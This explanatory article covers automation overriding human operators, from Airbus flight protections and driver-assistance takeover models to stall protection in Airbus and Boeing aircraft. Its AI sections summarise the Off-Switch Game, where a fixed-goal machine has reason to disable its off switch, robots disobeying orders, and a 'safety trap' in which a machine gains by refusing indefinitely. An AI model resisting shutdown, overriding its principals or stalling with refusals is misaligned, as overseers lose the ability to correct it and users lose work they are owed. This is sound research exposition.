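# When an autonomous system should override its operator: machine authority and the human chain of command

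## What it means for a machine to override its operator

A machine overrides its operator when it acts against the operator's order and its action takes effect. Many ordinary machines can do this. Some cars brake while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator, and a nuclear reactor can shut itself down without waiting for the control room. Armed forces work on the opposite principle, that people give the orders and answer for them.

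A clear case of such a conflict occurred on January 15, 2009. US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, hit a flock of geese after takeoff from New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, glided toward the Hudson River. Below 100 feet he began pulling back on the sidestick to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, and in the last 50 feet the stick was against its rear stop. The nose did not rise as far as that input called for. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the A320's flight computers keep the aircraft below that angle.

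The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, found that the wing's angle at touchdown was about 3.5 degrees below the aircraft's maximum, and that the same protection had let the captain pull fully back with no risk of a stall. The aircraft struck the water at 12.5 feet per second, more than three times the rate assumed in its certification for water landings. The rear fuselage gave way, but everyone survived. The NTSB attributed the hard touchdown partly to low airspeed on the approach.

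The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later wrote its own account of the accident, *Airbus SAS A320-214*. According to this account, the computer "does not execute the command" when a pilot asks for more than the limit allows. The pilots did not know the protection could weaken their inputs in this way, because Airbus training did not cover it.

The computer's decision is debatable. An aircraft that stalls just above the water drops onto it, but a captain looking at the river might have made good use of another degree or two. Airbus had settled the matter when it designed the aircraft, long before the bird strike. The general question is when a machine's action should override the order of the person in charge of it, and who should be able to reverse the result.

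### Warning, refusing, blocking and taking over

The mildest way a machine can oppose its operator is to warn, which leaves the decision with the operator. Flight 1549's ground proximity warning system produced 15 alerts between 300 feet and the water. The crew reasonably ignored them because they had no thrust to climb with. But warnings compete for attention, and Airbus had given ground alerts priority over the low-speed warning. The NTSB therefore thought the ground alerts had probably silenced the low-speed warning, which was the only one that might have helped.

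A refusal goes further. The machine does not carry out the order and takes no other action, as when a microwave oven will not start with its door open. The person can see at once that the order has failed and can look for another way.

Blocking is less visible because the machine still obeys the operator in general and cuts off only the part of an input that crosses a limit. This happened over the Hudson, where the captain could have mistaken the sluggish nose for the natural behavior of a slow, heavy aircraft. Engineers distinguish a hard protection, which the operator cannot exceed while it is active, from a soft protection, which resists but yields to deliberate extra effort.

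In a takeover, the machine acts by its own decision, in place of the operator or against the operator's input. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated cars, built this kind of takeover into its prototypes. If the automation reached its limits and the driver did not respond to a request to take the wheel, the car stopped itself safely and stayed stopped until the driver resumed control.

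It also matters whether the machine stops an action or starts one. Stopping usually seems the smaller power. A stopped train harms nobody, a condition engineers call a safe state. A machine that starts something, such as a steep turn or a missile launch, commits people to consequences they did not choose, and some of them are irreversible.

But the rule of thumb fails when a system has no safe state to stop in. In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), the NASA researcher Charles Billings described electronic engine controllers that cut an engine to idle when they detect that it is spinning too fast. He noted that some did this whether or not the other engines were running, and that the pilot could not lock the feature out. Idling the engine is the cautious choice on a test stand, but it may bring down an aircraft that has already lost its other engine.

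### What a chain of command is for

A chain of command is the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders pass down and responsibility passes up. It lets an organization act as a unit. Artillery crews who fire whenever they think best may hit the infantry they are supporting, so even a good individual decision can do damage if nobody else expected it. The chain also keeps force under lawful control, because a fighter pilot who releases a weapon uses authority delegated by superiors, who hold it from a government. Finally, it ensures that somebody answers for the result. A court can try a commander and a minister can dismiss one, but neither can hold a flight computer accountable in this way.

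Civil operators also work within a chain of command, though a looser one. On Flight 1549, the first officer was flying when the engines failed, and the captain then said "my aircraft" and took control. The air traffic controller offered runways at LaGuardia and then at Teterboro in New Jersey, but the captain declined them. A controller's instructions normally bind a pilot, but US regulations give the pilot in command nearly unlimited authority to keep a flight safe. The airline had written the crew's training syllabus, and the FAA had approved it.

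The computer held the nose down that afternoon because Airbus engineers had written the limit into its software, and the FAA had approved the A320 design in December 1988. Nobody in the chain of command gave the order that day. In effect, the computer was carrying out a standing order from people who were not there. So a machine can override its operator without defying the chain of command if it enforces a limit that the operator's superiors or regulators have accepted. From the operator's seat, this looks identical to a machine setting aside the whole chain, which is one reason to ask who set the limit and who can lift it.

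### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Arguments about overrides often go wrong because "being in charge" has several meanings. *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, by Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, includes four of them in its model of human control, along with autonomy and accountability.

- **Ability** is having the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time.
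- **Authority** is what a person or machine may do. It covers the right to exercise control and, separately, the right to change who has control.
- **Control** is actually influencing events so that they go the way one prefers.
- **Responsibility** is a duty that someone assigns beforehand and an account that someone demands afterward.

In a well-designed system these fit inside one another. Nobody should carry responsibility for more than they have authority over, and nobody should have authority over more than they are able to handle. If *R*, *A* and *B* stand for the portions of a task covered by a person's responsibility, authority and ability, the rule is

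*R* ≤ *A* ≤ *B*.

Control requires both ability and authority, but whoever has it may not exercise it. For example, a driver may be able and entitled to brake but not do so.

HAVEit's emergency braking shows how ability, authority and control can be divided between driver and machine. When a car ahead stops suddenly and the driver cannot react in time, the driver's ability to handle the situation is close to zero for a second or so. The automation can react and has authority to take over in exactly this situation, so it takes control. Yet the driver keeps the authority to take control back, which breaks the rule that authority should not exceed ability. The engineers knowingly accepted this mismatch because the law at the time required that a driver could always override the automation.

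Mistaken beliefs about who is in control are another hazard. If the driver thinks the car is steering while the car's software treats the driver as steering, nobody is steering. With the opposite error, both steer at once. HAVEit's designers worried more about the first error, and they had the automation withdraw only once it had evidence that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal.

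### Levels of automation

The best-known attempt to put the division of labor on a single scale came from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people could direct such vehicles, with their mechanical arms and sensors, at different degrees of automation. Their scale has ten levels, which later writers usually give in a shortened wording close to this:

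| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
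| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it judges that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

Through level 5, the machine needs a person's approval to act, but from level 6 on, the person's silence no longer prevents it from acting. In military and AI policy, the same boundary separates a "human in the loop", where nothing happens until a person approves, from a "human on the loop", where the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The value of having a human on the loop depends on how much time the person has to intervene. Whatever the manual calls it, a system that gives an operator watching six screens two seconds to veto an action is close to level 7.

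Taking back control creates its own problems. In the late 1970s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an experimental manipulator whose operator could interrupt the computer at any moment by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. But by then the computer had moved the arm, so the positions of the stick and the arm no longer matched, and the system needed a special transition state to resolve the difference.

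A single number also hides how much automation can vary within one system. Researchers, Sheridan among them, later divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) likewise treats automation as a property of specific tasks, not of the aircraft, and notes that aviation still has no standard terminology for it. On Flight 1549, the captain chose the river, the flap setting and the moment to pull back on the stick, which is somewhere near level 1, but the computer had final control over the angle of the wing, which is level 10. The scale ranks machines by how little approval they need and was not designed to describe a person and a machine giving conflicting commands at the same moment.

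### Billings's principle

The classic position is Billings's first principle of human-centered automation, that "the human operator must be in command". Later writers often phrase this as a claim about final authority, the power to decide what happens when human and machine disagree.

Billings gave two reasons. The pilot is responsible for the safety of the flight and must therefore have the authority to secure it. Automation also fails, sometimes in ways nobody predicted, so a person must be able to detect the failure and carry on. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety scientist Sidney Dekker recalls Billings making the first argument in a conversation about air traffic control, saying that nobody can hold a controller responsible for something over which the controller lacks full authority. This is the left half of the rule above, *R* ≤ *A*, applied as a requirement on designers.

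Billings held that operators must be involved in the operation to command it, and must be informed to be involved. The automation must also be predictable enough for a person to notice when it goes wrong. By that standard, the trouble on Flight 1549 began with training, since the crew could not have predicted a feature they had never been taught. Billings also wanted the machine to monitor the human, because people fail too.

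Billings allowed exceptions to his principle. He accepted that automation might assume command in situations defined in advance, provided the operator could easily countermand it. He called automation that did not meet this condition "insubordinate". He also advised designers not to take away the pilot's power to exceed operating limits "without truly compelling reasons". He preferred soft limits, which the pilot can override, because pilots had sometimes saved an aircraft, though with damage, by pulling harder than the airframe's legal limit allowed. A hard limit would have made those recoveries impossible.

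The principle later became a design rule. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 human factors standard, states that automated systems "shall prevent the removal of the user from the command role". Another clause advises against letting a machine veto a user who cannot override it, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". This exception is large, because many machines that overrule people were built for situations in which people have no time to decide.

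Here the two halves of the rule conflict. Billings argues that whoever is responsible for the flight must have the authority to decide. But authority should also not exceed ability (*A* ≤ *B*), and a person with half a second to act has very little ability. The engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki has used probability to argue formally that a machine should sometimes take control in such moments. Anyone who accepts his argument still has to answer Billings by explaining who is then responsible, since it can hardly be the operator alone.

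### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Final authority is of little use if the person holding it does not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own evidence, either by following its bad advice or by taking its silence as proof that nothing is wrong. A person with this bias may approve every recommendation at level 5, which makes their approval a formality.

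Billings found signs of the second form in airline cockpits. Manufacturers had installed certain warning devices as a backup in case the crew missed a step. After the devices had worked reliably for years, crews came to treat them as the main safeguard. In two takeoff accidents, at Detroit in 1987 and Dallas in 1988, the crews had apparently not checked that the aircraft was set up correctly, and the warning device also failed. The evidence is indirect, since nobody can show that those crews would have made the check without the device, but it suggests that a machine can make the person supervising it less effective.

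The opposite failing is disuse, when people ignore or switch off a machine that would have helped. Some pilots distrusted automatic systems that level an aircraft off at a chosen altitude, because the aircraft approached that altitude so fast that it seemed bound to overshoot. When they slowed the climb themselves, they canceled the function and the aircraft overshot. Early ground proximity warning systems gave so many false alarms that some crews disbelieved genuine ones, with fatal results.

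Making a system more sensitive reduces missed interventions, where the machine fails to act when it should, but increases false ones, where it steps in though nothing is wrong. More elaborate software can reduce both, but Billings warned that the added complexity makes the system less dependable. According to the FAA, users also find it harder to regain trust in a system after a failure than to form it in the first place. Billings concluded that it may be wiser to leave out a function that pilots badly want than to switch it on before it is reliable.

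## When taking control works better than warning

A warning prevents an accident only if the person acts on it in time, whereas a machine that takes control does not need the person to respond. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) used this difference in a small probability model of a car and its driver to examine whether a machine may take authority from a person on its own initiative. That idea is hard to reconcile with Billings's principle that the human must be in command. They concluded that the machine sometimes must take authority, although their formulas also show how much harm a computer can do when it is wrong.

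### A driver who fails to brake

In the first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver, perhaps distracted, does not brake. The computer makes up to two checks, either of which can be wrong. It checks the traffic and, if it classifies the situation as unsafe, checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it steps in.

Let U and S stand for a situation that is really unsafe or safe, and A and NA for a driver who is really acting or not acting. Quotation marks show the computer's verdict, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer classifies an unsafe situation as unsafe. A warning prevents the accident only if both checks are right and the driver then responds:

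P(prevented by warning) = P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA) · P(driver responds)

If the computer applies the brakes itself, the last factor drops out:

P(prevented by action) = P("U"|U) · P("NA"|NA)

Suppose each check is right 99% of the time and drivers respond to 70% of warnings. Automatic braking would then prevent 98% of these accidents, while a warning would prevent 69%. Even with perfect sensors, a warning would prevent only 70%.

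Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two checks fail independently. That is reasonable here because a car can detect quite reliably whether its driver is braking. For the same reason, the computer will seldom brake when the driver is already braking, and if it does, the driver may only feel slightly stronger braking than expected.

A false intervention on a clear road is more serious. Its probability is

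P(false intervention) = P("U"|S) · P("NA"|NA)

The check on the driver gives almost no protection against this error, because a driver on a clear road is right not to brake. The same formula applies to warnings and braking, but a needless warning annoys the driver and teaches them to distrust the system, while needless emergency braking may get the car hit from behind.

### A driver who starts a dangerous lane change

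In the second case, the driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer works in the opposite order. It infers what the driver intends, for instance from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

The system can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel (soft protection) or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection). Hard protection prevents the accident with probability P("A"|A) · P("U"|U). For a warning or soft protection, the probability of preventing the accident is this figure multiplied by the probability that the driver gives up the maneuver.

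| Response | If the lane change is dangerous | If the computer wrongly thinks it is dangerous | If the driver never meant to change lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Works if the driver heeds it | Annoys the driver | Annoys the driver |
| Soft protection | Works if the driver gives way | Driver can push through | Driver may not notice |
| Hard protection | Works if both checks are right | Driver loses a safe lane change | Driver may not notice |

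Hard protection is therefore the best of the three at preventing the accident, but also the most intrusive when the computer is wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan consider takeovers "effective and indispensable" in both cases, but they suggest letting the driver take control back from the machine, as soft protection does, rather than using hard protection everywhere.

Part of their reason is that drivers disliked hard protection. In driving-simulator experiments with a computer that made no errors, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept a car that blocked their lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it stop them from doing what they want. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007), the original report on one of these experiments, adds that participants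 accepted takeovers as long as the automation could not surprise them. But *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) found that soft protection may fail when a driver who is unsure of the situation reasons wrongly.

The independence assumption is less likely to hold for lane changes than for braking. A driver may keep looking in the mirror because a fast car is approaching, so the computer is most likely to misread the driver's intention when the lane is unsafe.

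Hard protection can also do harm when both checks are correct. Inagaki (2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる？* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), imagines a tanker full of gasoline braking suddenly, too close for the driver behind it to stop in time. A car is approaching in the next lane, so the computer correctly classifies changing lanes as dangerous. But staying behind the tanker may be worse, and hard protection prevents the driver from changing lanes. The 2012 model doesn't cover this case, because it classifies an action as safe or unsafe without comparing it with the alternatives.

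### When danger is rare

The formulas so far leave out how often danger occurs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a computer checks 10,000 moments in which the driver is not braking, and only one of them is unsafe. The computer will almost certainly brake in that one. But if it mistakes a safe moment for an unsafe one once in 1,000 times, it will also brake needlessly in about ten others. Only about 9% of its takeovers will then be responses to real danger, even though it judges almost every moment correctly.

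Whether this is acceptable depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability of danger given what the computer has detected, *L* the loss that a correct intervention avoids, and *C* the cost of a false one. Intervening gains *L* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is worthwhile when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Doctors face the same choice when they must decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Pauker and Kassirer worked out the medical version of the formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The two formulas are identical if *L* replaces *B* and *C* replaces *H*.

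In the braking example, a 9% chance of danger justifies braking only if the crash would be at least ten times as bad as a needless stop. On an empty road, the crash would almost certainly be that much worse. In dense, fast traffic, a sudden stop might itself cause a crash, so *C* is larger and the computer should need stronger evidence. If a false intervention does as much harm as the danger it is meant to prevent, the computer should intervene only when danger is more likely than not.

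The formula doesn't specify who decides how large *C* and *L* are. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how much a patient minds the harms of treatment, so two patients with the same symptoms can have different thresholds. A carmaker usually has to pick one setting for everybody. Inagaki and Sheridan think it almost impossible to find one that satisfies all drivers, since drivers differ in skill and how they see risk. They also expect engineers to err toward false alarms for fear of missing a real danger.

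A machine with a high rate of false interventions may still do better than a person. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between them by expected value, which requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both. Leaving out the human's errors means comparing the machine with an ideal operator, which will always favor the operator.

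### How time pressure changes the choice

The threshold above compares intervening with doing nothing, but the machine could often warn instead. Suppose the driver responds to a warning with probability *r*, and treat a false warning as costless. Taking control then has an advantage only in the cases where the driver would not have responded, and the threshold becomes

*p* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *r*)*L*)

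With the invented response rate of 70%, a crash would have to be about 34 times as bad as a needless stop to justify braking at a 9% chance of danger. As the time left to react shrinks, *r* falls toward zero and the required ratio falls back to ten. So the same evidence can justify only a warning when the driver has five seconds left, but a takeover when there is half a second. *r* also falls if drivers hear too many false warnings, because they stop responding.

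Waiting also gives the computer more information. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer can intervene wrongly less often by waiting until the last possible moment to decide. A warning that late would leave the driver no time to react, but automatic braking can still work because it doesn't depend on the driver's reaction.

*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a similar result for an engine failure during takeoff. If the engine fails below the decision speed, V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, the pilot should continue because too little runway remains to stop. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to stop. In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, and wrong or late decisions cause losses. The expected loss is lowest if the pilot decides when the aircraft is well below V1, and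 if the computer decides when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may be unable to tell whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

Inagaki and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with an improved display alone than when authority could pass between pilot and computer. The improved display showed "Go" or "Abort" so that the pilot would not have to interpret an "engine failure" message under pressure. That message means stop before V1 and go after it.

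Carmakers can build this sequence into a single system. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, proposes three layers of help. The car first helps the driver see and understand the situation, then warns the driver if their behavior does not fit the traffic, and takes control only if the problem continues or little time is left.

Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car did everything in an emergency, so carmakers presented automatic braking as a way to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid one. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on emergency braking, because it acts for only a few seconds. A driver gains almost nothing by leaving the job to it and has no time to step in if it fails. This is plausible, but the airline crews at Detroit and Dallas had apparently come to rely on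 a backup warning.

### When the machine is unsure what people want

In these models, the driver and the computer share the goal of avoiding a crash. A machine with broader tasks can also be wrong about what people want from it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when such a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. A machine that only pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

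In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The human knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's designers have given it the aim of benefiting the human. It has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

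If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. The human allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0. Without the human's help, the robot can do no better than max(E[*U*], 0). Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, because the robot gains information from the human's decision.

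An example with invented numbers shows how the result depends on human error. Suppose the robot assigns an 80% chance that its action is worth +10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, while waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is worth 8. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot should wait if the human errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the action is good, with the same payoffs, then by its own calculation it should bypass any human who errs more than about 2% of the time.

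Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a robot whose belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| · P(correction)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and its slope *π*′ shows how closely the human's choices follow the value of the action. P(correction) is the probability that the human reverses what the robot would otherwise have done. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and the human judges well, and less when it is confident and the human is erratic. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

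A robot that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it treats a sensible correction as a human mistake and so has a reason to prevent the correction. But a robot that is extremely unsure is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has.

The game also has only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn more about *U* and then decide for itself. Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of belief and human error, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) covers a series of decisions in which the machine learns when to ask.

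### Robots that second-guess orders

Each order a person gives reveals something about their preferences, and a robot could use this information to recognize when an order is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies such a robot. In its model, the human knows how much each feature of an outcome matters, and the robot estimates these weights from the orders. The human usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes, and serious mistakes are less likely than trivial ones.

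Milli and colleagues define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra value it produces compared with always obeying. Any gain therefore requires some disobedience. They prove that a robot with a correct model of the human, acting on its best estimate of the weights, does at least as well on average as an obedient one. The two behave identically only if the human never errs. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are in fact best, and its advantage is eventually largest with the people who make the most mistakes.

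The proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of human preferences, but Milli and colleagues doubt that any robot will, because those preferences are so complex. In simulations, they gave some robots models that left out features people care about. These robots disobeyed too often, and some produced less value than a robot that simply followed orders. For example, a delivery robot's model might include travel time and energy but not noise. If its owner tells it to take a longer route at night to avoid waking the neighbors, the robot can explain the order only as a mistake.

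Extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed a blindly obedient robot and eventually learned to ignore the extra features. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and calculates how often its model can explain an order considered on its own. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The test improved the performance of robots with missing features and, in the long run, did not harm robots with complete models. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

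### Refusing orders the person cannot judge

A well-trained guide dog will refuse when a handler who cannot see the traffic orders it into the road. This reverses the off-switch game, in which the human knows something the robot does not. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a person who proposes actions and a machine that either carries them out or refuses, leaving everything as it was. The person can recognize an action that leads directly to the goal, but only the machine can tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

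The person gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if harmed. The machine gains 1 for refusing a harmful order and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one. Its best strategy in a single round is to refuse harmful orders and obey the rest, so the person can safely propose actions without knowing which are dangerous. The machine needs no reward for reaching the goal, which should make it easier to build.

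Over many rounds, the machine can gain by stalling. Hornig and Mirsky define a safety trap as a set of situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal or out of the set. The person stays safe there but never reaches the goal, and the machine keeps earning a point for every harmful order it refuses. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the person can avoid such traps if a safe route to the goal exists. If the person keeps proposing an action that leads to the goal, each refusal lowers the machine's score, so it eventually does better to obey.

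This argument works best when the goal is one step away. When the goal is farther away, the person cannot tell useful steps from harmful ones. Suppose three of the four available actions are harmful and the person keeps choosing at random. A machine that refuses every order gains three points for every one it loses, so it is rewarded for never moving. A heavier penalty for refusing harmless orders would remove this incentive.

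The model also assumes that the surroundings never change and that the machine can always identify harmful actions. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that real systems make mistakes and may carry out a harmful order. Their payoffs are also too permissive when the machine is uncertain whether an order is harmful. In the version meant for training software, the machine loses 1 point for obeying a harmful order and gains 1 for refusing it, a difference of 2 points (*L* = 2). It loses 1 point for a needless refusal (*C* = 1). The threshold for refusing, *C*/(*C* + *L*), is therefore one-third, so a machine that considered each order separately would obey an order to lead its handler into a road with a 30% chance of harm.

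## Stall protection in Airbus and Boeing airliners

In normal operation, an Airbus has hard protection, which prevents the pilot from stalling it, while a Boeing 777 has soft protection, which makes stalling harder but still allows it. Official accident reports provide evidence on some of the arguments for each design.

### What a stall is

A wing produces lift by meeting the air at a slight upward tilt, the angle of attack. This differs from pitch, the angle of the nose above the horizon, because an aircraft doesn't always move in the direction its nose points. When US Airways Flight 1549 reached the Hudson, its nose was 9.5 degrees up but it was descending at 3.4 degrees, so its angle of attack was about 13 degrees.

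A larger angle between the wing and the oncoming air gives more lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing, lift falls and drag rises. This is a stall, and it can happen with the engines working perfectly. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, which goes against instinct in an aircraft that is already falling.

A slower aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to produce the same lift, so pilots use airspeed as a guide to how close they are to a stall. According to BEA (2012), the French air accident investigators' final report on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers its stall warning. The cockpit doesn't display the angle of attack.

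### How Airbus limits the pilot

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. A control law is the rule that relates stick movement to the aircraft's response. Under Airbus's normal law, pulling or pushing the stick commands a load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which pilots express in g. Moving it sideways commands a roll rate.

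The computers also measure the angle of attack. Once it passes a first threshold, called alpha protection, the position of the stick begins to command the angle directly. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to the threshold and stays there. If the pilot pulls all the way back, the angle can rise to a second threshold, alpha maximum, which is still below the stall. The thresholds depend on the shape of the wing. On Flight 1549, extending the flaps raised them from 8 and 11 degrees to 14.5 and 17.5, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

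The system can also add engine thrust by itself, so it can take over from the pilot as well as limit the pilot's inputs. Without enough thrust, a protected aircraft will descend but not stall.

Airbus lists further limits on speed, pitch, bank and load, including a load limit of 2.5 g. A level turn at a bank angle *φ* requires a load factor of 1/cos *φ*, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 2.5 g at about 66 degrees, so limiting bank also helps to keep turns within the load limit.

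These protections depend on sensors, and the computers remove some of them when the sensors disagree. The A330 has three airspeed measurements and normally uses the middle one. If one strays too far from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to alternate law. A fall of more than 30 knots in one second in the speed they are using has the same effect. At the time of the Air France accident, the A330's main laws worked like this:

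| Control law | What the stick commands | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Load factor and rate of roll | Hard limit on the angle of attack |
| Alternate | Load factor; roll control depends on the version | Warning only |
| Direct | Position of the control surfaces | Warning only |

The aircraft gives up protection because a hard limit acting on false data can endanger it, as happened on Qantas Flight 72. Airbus says normal law survives any single failure. The pilot has no single switch for leaving normal law, so an Airbus returns full authority to the pilot when its systems fail rather than at the pilot's request.

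### Boeing's alternative

Boeing's 777 is also fly-by-wire, but its limits are soft. *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999) describes how warnings appear and the controls become heavier as the pilot approaches a limit. A pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it, and a guarded switch gives the pilot direct control. The heavier controls also let the pilot feel that something is wrong, a cue the A320 does not give at low speed.

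Airways Magazine summarizes Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain" and reports that the controls imitate the feel of older, cable-operated aircraft, which experienced pilots recognize immediately.

Airbus gives a different reason for its choice, saying that protection lets pilots get the best performance from the aircraft with less risk of losing control or overstressing it. John Lauber, who headed the company's safety office in Washington, told Evans that the design was meant to keep aircraft out of situations that require more than 2.5 g. Most airline pilots rarely exceed 1.25 g in their careers, and Lauber saw little sense in letting them enter an unfamiliar part of the flight envelope during an emergency.

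When everything is working, the computer has final authority at the limit on an Airbus, while the pilot has it on a 777. Throughout the wide range of ordinary flight, an Airbus follows the pilot's orders. Boeing's computers also interpret the pilot's inputs and oppose some of them, and Airbus itself counts the 777 and 787 among aircraft with envelope protection. The common summary that Airbus overrides its pilots and Boeing does not is therefore too simple.

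Other manufacturers have combined the two approaches. The Canadair regional jet has a stick pusher that automatically pushes the nose down when a stall is near, but the captain can disconnect it with a switch.

### Would pulling harder help?

Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft development at the Air Line Pilots Association, argued for letting pilots exceed 2.5 g. Aircraft structures have a 50% safety margin, so they should withstand about 3.8 g, and overstressing a wing is less dangerous than hitting a mountain. Rogers proposed a sidestick button that pilots could press up to twice, with each press allowing an extra half g.

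Extra g is available only if the aircraft is flying fast enough. If *V* is its speed and *V*ₛ its stall speed in level flight, the greatest load factor it can reach before stalling is roughly

*n* = (*V* / *V*ₛ)²

An aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stall speed can reach only 1.7 g. It needs about 1.6 times its stall speed to reach 2.5 g, and below that speed Rogers's button would have no effect. Lauber objected that an extra half g could take a pilot from the edge of a stall into a full one, which is a reasonable fear near that speed.

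At higher speeds, Rogers has a stronger case. If a descending aircraft pulls up along a circular path, the height it loses is roughly

*h* = *V*²(1 − cos *γ*) / (*g*(*n* − 1))

where *γ* is the angle of descent and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 knots and a 20-degree descent, a 2.5 g pull-up loses about 320 feet and a 3.5 g pull-up about 190. The difference of 130 feet matters, since Evans writes that about 100 feet separates survival from death in most crashes of this kind.

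But at the same speed and angle, an aircraft descends about 170 feet per second. A pilot who hesitates for one second, for fear of stalling or breaking the aircraft, therefore loses more height than the extra g would save. Lauber argued that an Airbus pilot has no reason to hesitate. When the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches up to its best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies takeoff thrust. Whether hard limits help in such an emergency depends on how quickly and accurately real pilots pull up without them.

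### China Airlines 006

Evans used China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP without fly-by-wire limits, to illustrate the case for exceeding limits. On February 19, 1985, it was cruising at 41,000 feet toward Los Angeles when its outer right engine lost power. The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes how the autopilot, which could not use the rudder, turned the control wheel farther and farther left to keep the wings level. After the wheel reached the autopilot's limit of about 23 degrees, the aircraft began to roll right.

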